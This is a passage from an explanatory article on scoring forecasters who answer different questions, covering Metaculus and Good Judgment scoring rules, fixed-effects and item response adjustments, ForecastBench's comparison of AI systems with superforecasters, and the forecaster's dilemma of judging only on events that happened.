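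An average of relative scores, unlike a sum, again gives good forecasters a reason to skip questions. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a good forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. On Good Judgment Open's scale, where Brier scores run from 0 to 2, she can beat the crowd by only 0.005. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering would make her average worse, but if she skips the question, the platform doesn't get her information.

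A forecaster's lead also depends on who else has answered, so she can increase it by choosing questions that attract weak forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen describe an extreme case in which she creates fake accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has chosen.

### Choosing when to answer

Questions often stay open for months, and a forecast stands until its author changes it. Platforms usually score a forecast for each day it stands and average the scores. Metaculus suggests thinking of each day as a separate question. On this view, a forecaster who joins late is choosing the easiest questions, because the answer is often nearly known by then.

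Schuler and colleagues point out that the Brier score used in well-known research on forecasting tournaments covers only the days on which a person had an active forecast. On a question that is open for 100 days and resolves yes, one forecaster might say 60% for 90 days, then 98% for the last ten, after the news has nearly settled the matter. Her average score is 0.144. Another forecaster who joins on day 91 and says 98% gets a better score, 0.0004, although their forecasts were identical on every day both were active.

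Metaculus averages scores over the whole life of the question and counts the days before a person's first forecast as 0. With baseline scores, the early forecaster in this example would get +33 and the latecomer +10. Metaculus also calculates each person's coverage, its term for the share of a question's life during which they had an active forecast. The latecomer's would be 10%.

Timing can still help when the score compares people with a crowd that has stopped updating its forecasts. Suppose that everyone forecast 50% two months ago, and that news since then has raised the chance to 95%. A newcomer who has read the news expects a peer score of about +49 for the time her forecast stands. If the crowd were up to date at 70% and she correctly judged the chance to be 80%, she would expect less than +3, about one-nineteenth as much. Finding outdated questions does help the platform, because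 her forecast moves the crowd's in the right direction, but it mostly shows that she was paying attention.

Frequent updating has a similar effect. Suppose that in January an event has a 20% chance of happening by the end of the year, with the same risk each month. If it hasn't happened by July, the chance is about 11%, and by December it is below 2%. A forecaster who never updated her January forecast of 20% would be off by 18 points in December, which adds 0.033 to her expected Brier score for those days. Misjudging the probability by ten points would add only 0.01. Metaculus acknowledges that people can score poorly because they had no time to update, rather than because they judged badly. It still averages scores over time because it wants to give its readers accurate forecasts throughout a question's life.

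Metaculus' current *Scores FAQ* describes a spot score, which avoids most of these problems. It applies the usual baseline or peer formula to the forecast standing at one moment, normally when the community prediction first becomes visible, so coverage is either 100% or 0%. Forecasters can't gain by joining late, updating every day or copying a community prediction they can't yet see. However, they can still choose their questions, and a spot score doesn't measure how well they respond to later news.

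A less obvious problem is that early resolution can reward exaggerated forecasts. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who is forecasting whether he will lose his job this year. He has a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week and, if he survives it, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. His honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Suppose the platform averages his score only over the days until the question resolves. If he is fired this week, his first forecast determines his whole score, but if he survives the review, it counts for only one week of 52. The first forecast therefore counts heavily only if the answer is yes, so he gains by raising it above 24%.

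| Expected baseline score | Honest forecasts | 99% this week, then 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average until the question resolves | +36 | +68 |
| Average until the scheduled end, with 0 after resolution | +56 | +48 |

Metaculus uses the method in the bottom row. Schuler and colleagues describe an accuracy score that divides by the number of days people could forecast, so it has the same weakness if a question closes as soon as the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen report that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule is not proper, and that a forecaster can sometimes improve her expected score by entering a probability much higher than the one she believes.

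### Why Metaculus keeps several leaderboards

Metaculus redesigned its rankings in 2023. It doubts that any single metric can capture forecasting skill, so it keeps separate leaderboards for different kinds of forecaster.

The baseline leaderboard ranks people by the sum of their baseline scores. Metaculus intended it for newcomers and those who like to answer everything, and wanted a number that people could reliably raise with time, effort and skill. The peer leaderboard is for people who prefer to work hard on fewer questions.

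The peer leaderboard was harder to design. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40, and wherever it set the minimum, the winners had answered little more than that. Metaculus ran these tests on past forecasts, so people could hardly have been aiming for the minimum. Averages over fewer questions vary more by chance, so the most extreme averages tend to belong to people who have only just qualified. A published minimum would also give anyone with a lucky average a reason to stop answering once they reached it.

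Metaculus decided to add imaginary questions with a score of 0 until everyone had at least 40. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, it has since changed the formula to

peer accuracy = sum of peer scores / sum of coverages

and it treats any total coverage below 30 as 30. A forecaster with one spectacular +100 and nothing else gets 3.3.

The best strategy changes when her coverage reaches 30. Below that, the denominator is fixed, so any question on which she expects a positive peer score will help her. Above it, a question helps only if she expects a better score per unit of coverage than she already has. Metaculus recognized that this could discourage people from answering, and considered letting them decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether it should count toward their average. They couldn't change that decision later, so nobody could remove a question after seeing how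 it was going. People could then forecast on other questions without affecting their average, but the questions that counted would be even more selected.

Dividing by coverage removed a penalty for joining a question late. A forecaster with an average of +20 over 40 questions might join another question halfway through and score +20 for the rest of the time it is open. Under the old rule, she would get only +10 for that question because she missed the first half, and her average would fall, whereas under the current rule her average stays at +20.

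But the old rule had also discouraged hunting for out-of-date questions. Suppose the same forecaster finds the forgotten question described above with only a tenth of its life left. She earns about +5 on it. The old rule would have lowered her average to 19.6, while the current one raises it slightly, to 20.1. A simple average treats a forecaster who joined late because she was busy the same as one who waited for the crowd's forecast to go out of date.

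Metaculus tournaments rank forecasters by the sum of their peer scores, and a skipped question counts as 0. The prize is proportional to the square of the sum, so a forecaster with twice the total wins four times as much money. Metaculus says that this encourages people to answer every question and to answer early. Squaring also slightly favors taking risks. A total that is always 200 has a square of 40,000, while a total that averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100 has an average square of 50,000. Over many independent questions, a good forecaster's expected total grows faster than its standard deviation, so the advantage of taking risks matters less. This is probably why Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

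### Filling blanks with the group's median

Another way to compare people who answered different questions is to fill each blank with the group's median forecast and score everyone on the full list. If the median on the coin flips was 50%, this method puts Ben just behind Ann. It works well here because Ben would have said 50% anyway.

This rule works less well when the group knows more than Ben does. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, the group's median forecast is 35% and Ben would say 60%. His expected score is 0.30 if he answers and 0.21, the median's expected score, if he leaves the question blank. Lower is better, so the rule rewards him for recognizing that others know better. That is reasonable if the user of his forecasts will also have the group's median to fall back on, but misleading if the user wants to hire Ben to forecast alone.

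The median is also hard to beat, so a person who answers nothing can rank above most of those who try. Metaculus had this problem with its older relative score, which compared each forecast with the median of the others. People got a 0 for the days before their first forecast, as if they had entered the median. Most forecasters ended up with negative totals. Metaculus says that many found this demoralizing and that it discouraged people from joining tournaments.

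To make up for this, its tournaments at the time calculated each person's share of the prize by multiplying the exponential of their total score by their average coverage, so someone who never forecast got nothing. A forecaster who had covered ten questions out of twenty could raise her coverage by 10%, from 10/20 to 11/20, by answering one more. That was worth doing unless it lowered her total score by more than about 0.095. The rule therefore rewarded people for answering more questions even if they did slightly worse than the median on them.

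Schuler and colleagues suggest giving the worst possible score for every day without a forecast, and giving more weight to days closer to the outcome. On a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), a day without a forecast gets 2 and a forecast of 50% gets 0.5, so forecasters do better by answering immediately, even if they know nothing. But the score then depends heavily on how many days a forecaster covers. Someone who misses the first half of a long question and is perfect for the rest gets about 0.7, which is worse than saying 50% throughout. *Individual Foresight*, a later article on the same problem, proposes several strictly proper scores that account for timing, and compares them with existing ones on data from 9,694 forecasters.

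### Should forecasters be free to choose?

Letting forecasters choose their questions has advantages for a platform that wants good forecasts. Suppose that ten virologists and ten economists forecast an event with a 90% chance. The virologists all say 90%, and the economists have no idea and say 50%. The average of all twenty is 70%, which adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. If the economists had skipped the question, the average would have been 90%. Sempere and Lawsen criticize selective answering but accept that it may direct people's attention to where it is most useful. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to "focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off".

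This argument assumes that people know what they are good at, and that enough of them want to answer the questions that matter. It also concerns the quality of the crowd's forecasts, not who the best forecaster is. If a virologist will only ever forecast disease outbreaks, outbreaks are her target population and a record confined to them is a fair test. But a client who plans to assign her questions on trade policy learns little from that record, however good it is.

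Merkle and colleagues, who found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions, also used people's choices to measure ability. They started with a psychometric model, which estimates each person's ability from their forecasts, and extended it to include which questions each person had chosen. Comparing it with a simpler model, they concluded that these choices provided useful information beyond the forecasts themselves. With such a model, a short list of answers would count slightly against a forecaster. (The next section explains how models of this kind compare people who answered different questions.)

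The finding makes it harder to assume that people with selective records are usually weak forecasters hiding their failures. But it concerns how many questions people answered, not which ones, and good forecasters could answer more questions while still favoring easy ones. It also doesn't show why people who answer more questions tend to forecast better. Practice may improve their forecasts, or people who do badly may lose interest and stop.

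Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could also give people a new incentive to participate. That might weaken the link between participation and ability that the model relies on. If forecasters knew that answering more questions would raise their estimated ability, weak ones could answer the remaining questions by copying the crowd.

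## How can forecasters who answered different questions be compared?

When forecasters choose their own questions, their records only partly overlap. The safest way to rank them is to compare only their answers to the questions they have in common. Other methods use more of the data but require assumptions about how forecasters would have done on the questions they skipped.

Suppose forecaster A answers questions 1 and 2, and forecaster B answers questions 2 and 3. They get these Brier scores, where lower is better.

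| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | no answer | 0.25 |
| B | no answer | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

B has the better average, but A did better on the only question they both answered.

### Scoring only the shared questions

A cautious judge can compare A and B on question 2 alone, where A leads by 0.05. If they shared many questions, she would average the differences between their scores on each one. She doesn't need to know how hard any question was, because both forecasters answered the same ones.

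Comparing forecasters question by question also makes small differences in skill easier to detect. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested several AI forecasting systems on past questions and attributed 62% of the variance in their performance to question difficulty. Comparing two systems on each question removes that part of the variance.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the more recent questions, four Claude models had average Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. One of them, Opus 4.1, averaged 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, so the subject affected scores far more than the choice among these four models did. Another, Sonnet 4.6, gave usable answers to only 1,152 of about 1,500 recent questions. The researchers therefore compared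 each pair of models only on questions both had answered.

The method quickly runs out of data when there are many forecasters. If 20 people each answer a random 80% of the questions, only about 1% of the questions will have answers from all 20. The shared questions may also be unusual. Ann and Ben, in the earlier example, shared only the fifty near-certain events. A comparison on those events correctly puts Ann ahead, but it can't show how Ben would do on the coin flips.

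*Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to software that scores epidemic forecasts, advises analysts to look at the pattern of gaps before adjusting any scores. One model may forecast cases but never deaths, while another may have gaps because its system failed on some days. If the user cares about deaths, restricting the comparison to cases would leave out what she wants to know.

### Subtracting a reference forecast

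A judge can use all four scores in the example if some reference forecast, such as a market price, exists for every question. She subtracts the reference's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the reference scored 0.32, 0.23 and 0.06 on the three questions. A beat it by 0.02 and 0.03, or 0.025 on average. B was worse by 0.02 on question 2 and better by 0.01 on question 3, which makes her worse by 0.005 on average. A now ranks first. (The peer score uses the other forecasters as the reference.)

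Subtracting a reference score affects the ranking only when forecasters have answered different questions. If everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction shifts every average by the same amount, as *Beyond Brier*, a preprint from a forecasting firm, points out.

The judge has to assume that a forecaster's average lead over the reference would be the same on the questions she skipped. This is doubtful for near-certain events, where nobody can beat an accurate market price by much. The reference also has to be about equally accurate on all questions. If market prices are accurate on elections but inaccurate on obscure questions, a forecaster who answers only obscure questions has a reference that is easier to beat.

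### Estimating the difficulty of each question

If no reference forecast exists, a judge can estimate the difficulty of the questions from the forecasters' own scores. The usual model is called two-way fixed effects:

score of forecaster i on question j = αᵢ + βⱼ + noise

Here αᵢ is a number for each forecaster, lower for better ones, and βⱼ is a number for each question, higher for harder ones. The analyst uses a computer to find the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared noise terms. Adding 0.1 to every forecaster's number and subtracting 0.1 from every question's would leave all the predicted scores the same, so the analyst also requires the forecasters' numbers to average 0.

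In the example, the model fits the four scores exactly. A's effect is −0.025 and B's is +0.025, so A ranks first by 0.05. The effects for questions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.325, 0.225 and 0.025, so question 1 comes out as the hardest and question 3 as very easy.

All of this lead comes from question 2. Only A answered question 1, so if she had scored 0.60 on it, the estimated question effect would have been 0.30 higher and her lead would have been the same. With two forecasters, fixed effects therefore give the same answer as scoring only the shared questions. They are more useful with three or more, because they also use indirect comparisons.

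The model assumes that A's lead over B is the same on every question, apart from noise. It fills the gaps in the table by predicting that B would have scored 0.35 on question 1 and that A would have scored 0.00 on question 3. A score of 0.00 is perfect, which is already hard to believe. If B had scored 0.03 on question 3 instead of 0.05, the model would have predicted an impossible score of −0.02 for A.

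The ranking can be wrong if differences in skill vary with question difficulty. Suppose B would really have scored 0.27 on question 1, and A, who is too cautious about near-certain events, would have scored 0.10 on question 3. Over all three questions, A would average 0.20 and B 0.19, so B would be slightly better, but no one could tell this from the four observed scores.

In Li and colleagues' data, the gap between two models can vary a lot by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.1 by 0.009 across all the recent questions, but by 0.127 on the 34 questions about geopolitics. A difference on 34 questions is partly luck, but if the two models had shared only those questions, a fixed-effects model would have applied the larger gap to every question.

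### Chains of shared questions

Forecasters who have no question in common can still be compared through a third forecaster. Suppose a new forecaster, C, scores 0.02 on question 3 and 0.40 on question 4. C beats B by 0.03 on question 3, and A beats B by 0.05 on question 2, so the fixed-effects model puts A ahead of C by 0.02.

If B had not answered question 3, C would have no question in common with the others. Her scores would then fit equally well whether she was an excellent forecaster who got hard questions or a poor one who got easy questions. A program may still print a ranking, but the order would come from an arbitrary choice in the software.

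Long chains are also less precise, because the error in each link adds to the total. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.01, a comparison through four links has a standard error of 0.02.

Murphy's results show how much can depend on the choice of link. They use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)), so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 50. An AI system called Foresight scored 81.0 on one batch of 100 market questions, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 79.5 on another. Three other forecasts covered both batches and could each serve as the link: Murphy's own system (BLF), one by the company Cassi AI, and the market price.

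| Link | Link's score on Grok's batch | Link's score on Foresight's batch | Implied leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's BLF | 81.3 | 86.7 | Grok, by about 4 |
| Cassi AI | 80.1 | 84.2 | Grok, by about 3 |
| Market price | 81.4 | 81.6 | Foresight, by about 1 |

Judging by the two AI links, Foresight had much easier questions and Grok is better, but the market price implies that the batches were equally hard and Foresight is better. The second batch may have been easier for AI systems but not for traders, or the two AI systems may have been lucky on it. With only 100 questions in each batch, we can't tell which explanation is right.

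### Item response models

Schools have long had a similar problem, because students often sit different versions of a test with only some questions in common. Item response models, which psychologists developed for such tests, allow the gap between two people to depend on how hard the question is. A common version is

chance that a student answers correctly = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Take one student with an ability of 1, another with an ability of 0, and questions with a discrimination of 1. On a question of difficulty 0, their chances are 73% and 50%. On a very easy question, with a difficulty of −3, they are 98% and 95%. On a very hard one, with a difficulty of 3, they are 12% and 5%. The same difference in ability produces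 a gap of 23, 3 or 7 percentage points.

Forecasters give probabilities instead of right or wrong answers, so the model needs some changes. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo and colleagues jointly estimate forecasters' expertise and the difficulty and discrimination of events, all on one scale. The model by Merkle and colleagues, described in the previous section, belongs to the same family. In these models, a question that is close to a coin flip has low discrimination, so a forecaster's result on it has little effect on her estimated ability.

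These models need more data than fixed effects because they estimate at least two numbers for each question. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a recent study of a forecasting test, found that discrimination was hard to estimate reliably without a larger sample, so it fixed discrimination at 1 for every question in its comparison over time. The other question parameters were reasonably stable over a month, but the difficulty of a real question also depends on when a person answers it.

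A single ability number also can't describe a virologist who is excellent on epidemics and poor on elections. Unless the model includes people's choices of questions, as Merkle and colleagues' version does, it assumes that, after accounting for ability and difficulty, people's reasons for skipping a question are unrelated to how well they would have done on it. But B may have skipped question 1 because she knew she would do badly on it.

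### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

The best-known recent use of these methods is in ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It publishes 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated data. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average.

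ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024. New AI systems can't fairly answer the questions from that day because many of the outcomes are now known.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the institute estimates the difficulty of each question and subtracts it from the forecaster's Brier score. For dataset questions, the difficulty comes from a two-way fixed-effects model. For market questions, it is the Brier score of the market price, so the adjusted score measures how much better or worse the forecaster did than the market. Dominus adds that a separate leaderboard for language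 models without tools uses fixed effects for market questions too.

In autumn 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the two had no questions in common, so they were compared only indirectly, through other models.

ForecastBench gives entrants little room to choose their questions. Dominus reports that a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that the benchmark fills each missing forecast with 50%, which scores 0.25. Copying the market price scores about 0.077 on average on market questions, so a missing forecast there scores about 0.17 worse. A system that missed 5% of the market questions instead of copying the price would worsen its average by almost 0.009, half of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

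Filling gaps this way discourages skipping, but the resulting score combines forecasting skill with reliability. Murphy ran into this problem when testing whether the model Kimi K2.5 forecast better if it kept a running summary of its beliefs. The model submitted answers to 82.4% of market questions with the summary and only 6.2% without it. A failed run without the summary counted as a 50% forecast, but a failed run with it kept the latest intermediate forecast, so the summary appeared to improve the forecasts greatly. Murphy left the result out because it mixed forecast quality with the ability to recover from a failed submission.

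The institute also tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus gives the results from its technical report as rank correlations, where 1 means the method recovers the true order exactly.

| Method | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Score relative to a reference forecast | 0.78 |
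| Unadjusted Brier score | 0.64 |

The adjustment clearly helps in these simulations, but a method can rank a long list of entrants roughly correctly and still reverse the top two.

Dominus checked the adjustment on 423,396 real forecasts and found that skill differences vary with difficulty. When the market's Brier score on a question was higher by 0.10, the average entrant's was higher by only about 0.067. The average entrant therefore does better relative to the market on harder questions, so a set of hard questions can make an entrant look better than it is, even after adjustment. This mattered little for the superforecasters, whose lead over the market would change only from 0.0173 to 0.0179 if their questions had the same mix of market prices as the whole pool.

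### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tested whether the superforecasters' remaining lead over several AI systems could be due to chance. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favorable to the superforecasters if they and the AI system were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

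The institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the statistical extrapolation from them becomes less reliable with time. It added that the results could change as more questions resolved, and that many uncertainty ranges overlapped so much that the data fitted parity better than a clear AI lead.

A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, since a small or noisy sample can also produce one. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. Dominus estimates that the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 on those questions, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The estimated lead for Cassi AI's system is 0.0220, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403.

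If the two errors are independent, the gap could plausibly be anything from 0.029 in Cassi AI's favor to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor. In 2025 the superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by 0.020 across all questions. The market data therefore can't rule out that a human lead of that size remains, or that the AI system has a larger lead.

The institute has some interest in announcing milestones, because they bring attention to its benchmark. But it is unlikely to be biased toward AI over superforecasters, since Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, co-wrote the original ForecastBench paper.

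### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI systems. About a week after the institute's announcement, it objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. In April, Good Judgment had estimated in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that about eight of them answered each question, while a basic commercial job uses at least 16.

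These objections are reasonable if the goal is to measure the best forecast a team of people can produce, but they matter less if it is to measure the typical accuracy of skilled individuals. The comparison also favored the humans in one way, because it set a single AI model against the median of a group of superforecasters, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results pointed out. A group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts.

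The age of the human forecasts could bias the result in either direction. On market questions, the comparison assumes that market prices are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders use AI, today's AI systems are being measured against a harder benchmark than the superforecasters were, and the adjustment understates the AI systems' skill. It overstates their skill if prices have become less accurate.

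Good Judgment also questioned whether the market questions test judgment about unusual events. Some, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered largely from statistics. If a government wants forecasts about new political crises, ForecastBench covers a different kind of question, and no adjustment for difficulty can correct for that difference.

Good Judgment also cited as evidence a test in the *Financial Times* of forecasts about US interest rate decisions. An AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The test covered few events, because the US central bank has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and it ran the AI system on past decisions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, cautions against trusting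 claims of parity from such tests because information about the outcome can leak into them. But leakage would have helped the AI system, so it can't explain why the system failed to beat the market.

### The score for copying the market

Every entrant on the main leaderboard can see a market price for each market question, so copying the price is an obvious strategy. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. It submitted exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecasts and the prices was half a percentage point.

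Dominus calculated what an entrant would score by copying every price. The benchmark measures difficulty by the price on the day forecasts are due, so an entrant who could submit that price every time would have an adjusted score of exactly zero, equivalent to 72.3 on the published index in August 2026. The price in the instructions is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077. Copying it would score about 70.9 on the index.

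Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.9 or less. Repeating the number entrants were given might have scored at least as well. Looking up the current price would have scored only about 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6, so neither was merely copying.

The institute also runs its own plain models with and without the market price. Their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Most of the models' apparent forecasting ability came from the market price, and they still did worse than the price alone.

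The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some wrote that they had used them. The market column therefore measures how much a forecaster, human or machine, can add to a price. That is useful to someone who will always have a market to consult, but it is little evidence of how well a forecaster would do on questions that no market covers.

### Did anyone beat the market price?

Dominus tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

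This correction is needed because some entrants will look good by chance. Dominus found that 90 of the entries could plausibly be exactly as good as the price. If they all were, about two would still pass an ordinary test for beating it. In fact, two passed, Cassi AI's system with a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters with a p-value of 0.017.

The correction, known as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of them with 0.05 × k / 527. The smallest has to be below 0.0001 to pass on its own, and 0.004 would pass only if more than 40 entries had results at least that strong. This protects against lucky winners, but one or two truly better forecasters could easily fail. The finding that nobody "demonstrably" beat the market therefore doesn't show that nobody can.

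Dominus argues that the two uncorrected results still deserve attention because the institute and Good Judgment had named these forecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were in the comparison before any questions resolved, but less convincing for Cassi AI. The institute singled out Cassi AI's system because it had the best results on the leaderboard, and Dominus tested it on largely the same results a few weeks later. The system's p-value of 0.004 exaggerates the evidence because it doesn't account for the hundreds of other entries that could have come first.

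Dominus posts under a single name and states no affiliation, so readers can't judge whether Dominus has a stake in the dispute. But the analysis includes its code and a method for recomputing the figures.

### Why the superforecasters' index fell

In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

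The institute introduced the Brier Index because people find squared probabilities hard to interpret. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it by the formula given above. Before applying the formula, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all the questions back to each adjusted score. For the superforecasters in August, this gave

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

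where 0.0769 is the average Brier score of the market price and 0.0173 is the superforecasters' lead over it. In April the first number was only about 0.056. As more questions resolved, the market's average Brier score rose by more than a third, and everyone's index fell unless they had improved. Working backwards from the published figures shows what really changed.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
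|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score of the market price | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters, compared with the price | better by 0.017 | better by 0.017 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, compared with the price | worse by 0.002 | better by 0.022 |
| Best AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

A reader who followed only the index would think that the superforecasters had become much worse and the best AI system slightly better. In fact the superforecasters' record against the market stayed the same, and the leading AI system went from about level with the price to well ahead of it. On August's scale, April's best AI system would have scored about 72. (The leader in August was a newer entry, which may also have had some luck.)

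Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that on a single question it equals the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking. Switching to the index also moved the institute's projected date for parity from March to May 2027 without any new data, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

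### Tests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions

Many people now treat it as settled that AI forecasters match the best humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) says that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as examples.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on the same list of questions, so their results can be compared without estimating how difficult the questions were. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the cup for the first time in September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. But the ranking also rewards answering every question and updating forecasts constantly, which is easier for a machine.

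Metaculus also runs regular contests between teams of professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Their margin was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment's reply in July cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals led every contest "by a large margin". That claim was out of date by September, when Metaculus published the spring results as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

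These contests are better evidence of near parity than ForecastBench's comparison with 2024, because they don't depend on a chain of other models or on the market being equally accurate in both years. Individual results still varied. In the summer contest, professionals took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, but six of the ten professionals finished below at least one AI system.

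The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. If current AI systems answer the same questions, the institute can compare them directly with people. Good Judgment worries that another one-time round would also soon be out of date. It would prefer a continuing competition in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers suggest the questions.

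## What goes wrong when forecasts are judged only on events that happened?

People often look back at forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. Suppose a river floods in one year out of ten on average, and nobody can predict which year it will be. An honest forecaster gives a flood a 10% chance every year, while an alarmist always says a flood is certain. In a flood year, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81 and the alarmist's is a perfect 0. Over all years, the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.09 and the alarmist's is 0.90, but a judge who looks only at flood years would prefer the alarmist.

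Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy, and a forecaster has to choose between honesty and her reputation. Forecasters can also face criminal charges. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official.

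### Why weighting by outcome rewards exaggeration

Ignoring the dry years is an extreme way of giving some outcomes more weight than others. Milder weights also distort forecasts. Say that a judge multiplies the Brier score by w₁ if the event happens and by w₀ if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a score of

w₁p(1 − q)² + w₀(1 − p)q²

which is lowest at

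q = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

If the judge gives dry years no weight (w₀ = 0), the best report is always 100%. If the judge gives a flood year nine times the weight of a dry year, the best report for a forecaster who believes 10% is 50%. Her true belief is the best report only if the two weights are equal or she is certain.

Gneiting and Ranjan proved a general version in 2011, which Lerch and colleagues restate. Let g(y) be the probability that the forecaster gives to each outcome y, and let S₀ be any proper score, meaning one that makes honest reporting optimal. If the judge multiplies S₀ by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, her best report is no longer g but

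h(y) = w(y)g(y) / C, where C is the sum of w(z)g(z) over all outcomes z

The proof starts with the forecaster's expected weighted score if she reports f, which is the sum of g(y)w(y)S₀(f, y) over all outcomes. Since g(y)w(y) equals C × h(y), this is C times the sum of h(y)S₀(f, y). Her report doesn't affect C, which depends only on her beliefs and the judge's weights. The h(y) add up to 1, so the remaining sum is the ordinary expected score of a person who believes h. The original score is proper, so that person does best to report h, and so does the forecaster.

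For example, a forecaster might believe that there is a 90% chance of no flood, an 8% chance of a minor flood and a 2% chance of a severe one. If the judge will look only at flood years, she should report an 80% chance of a minor flood and a 20% chance of a severe one. Her report still gives the relative likelihood of the two kinds of flood, but it leaves out her most useful information, that there will probably be no flood.

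(Giving dry years a weight of zero isn't quite the same as removing them, because they still count in the denominator of the average. But this scales every forecaster's average by the same factor, so the ranking is the same.)

### An experiment with an extremist

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and luck. The outcomes had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and luck accounted for two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run average and always forecast 0. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error.

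| | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
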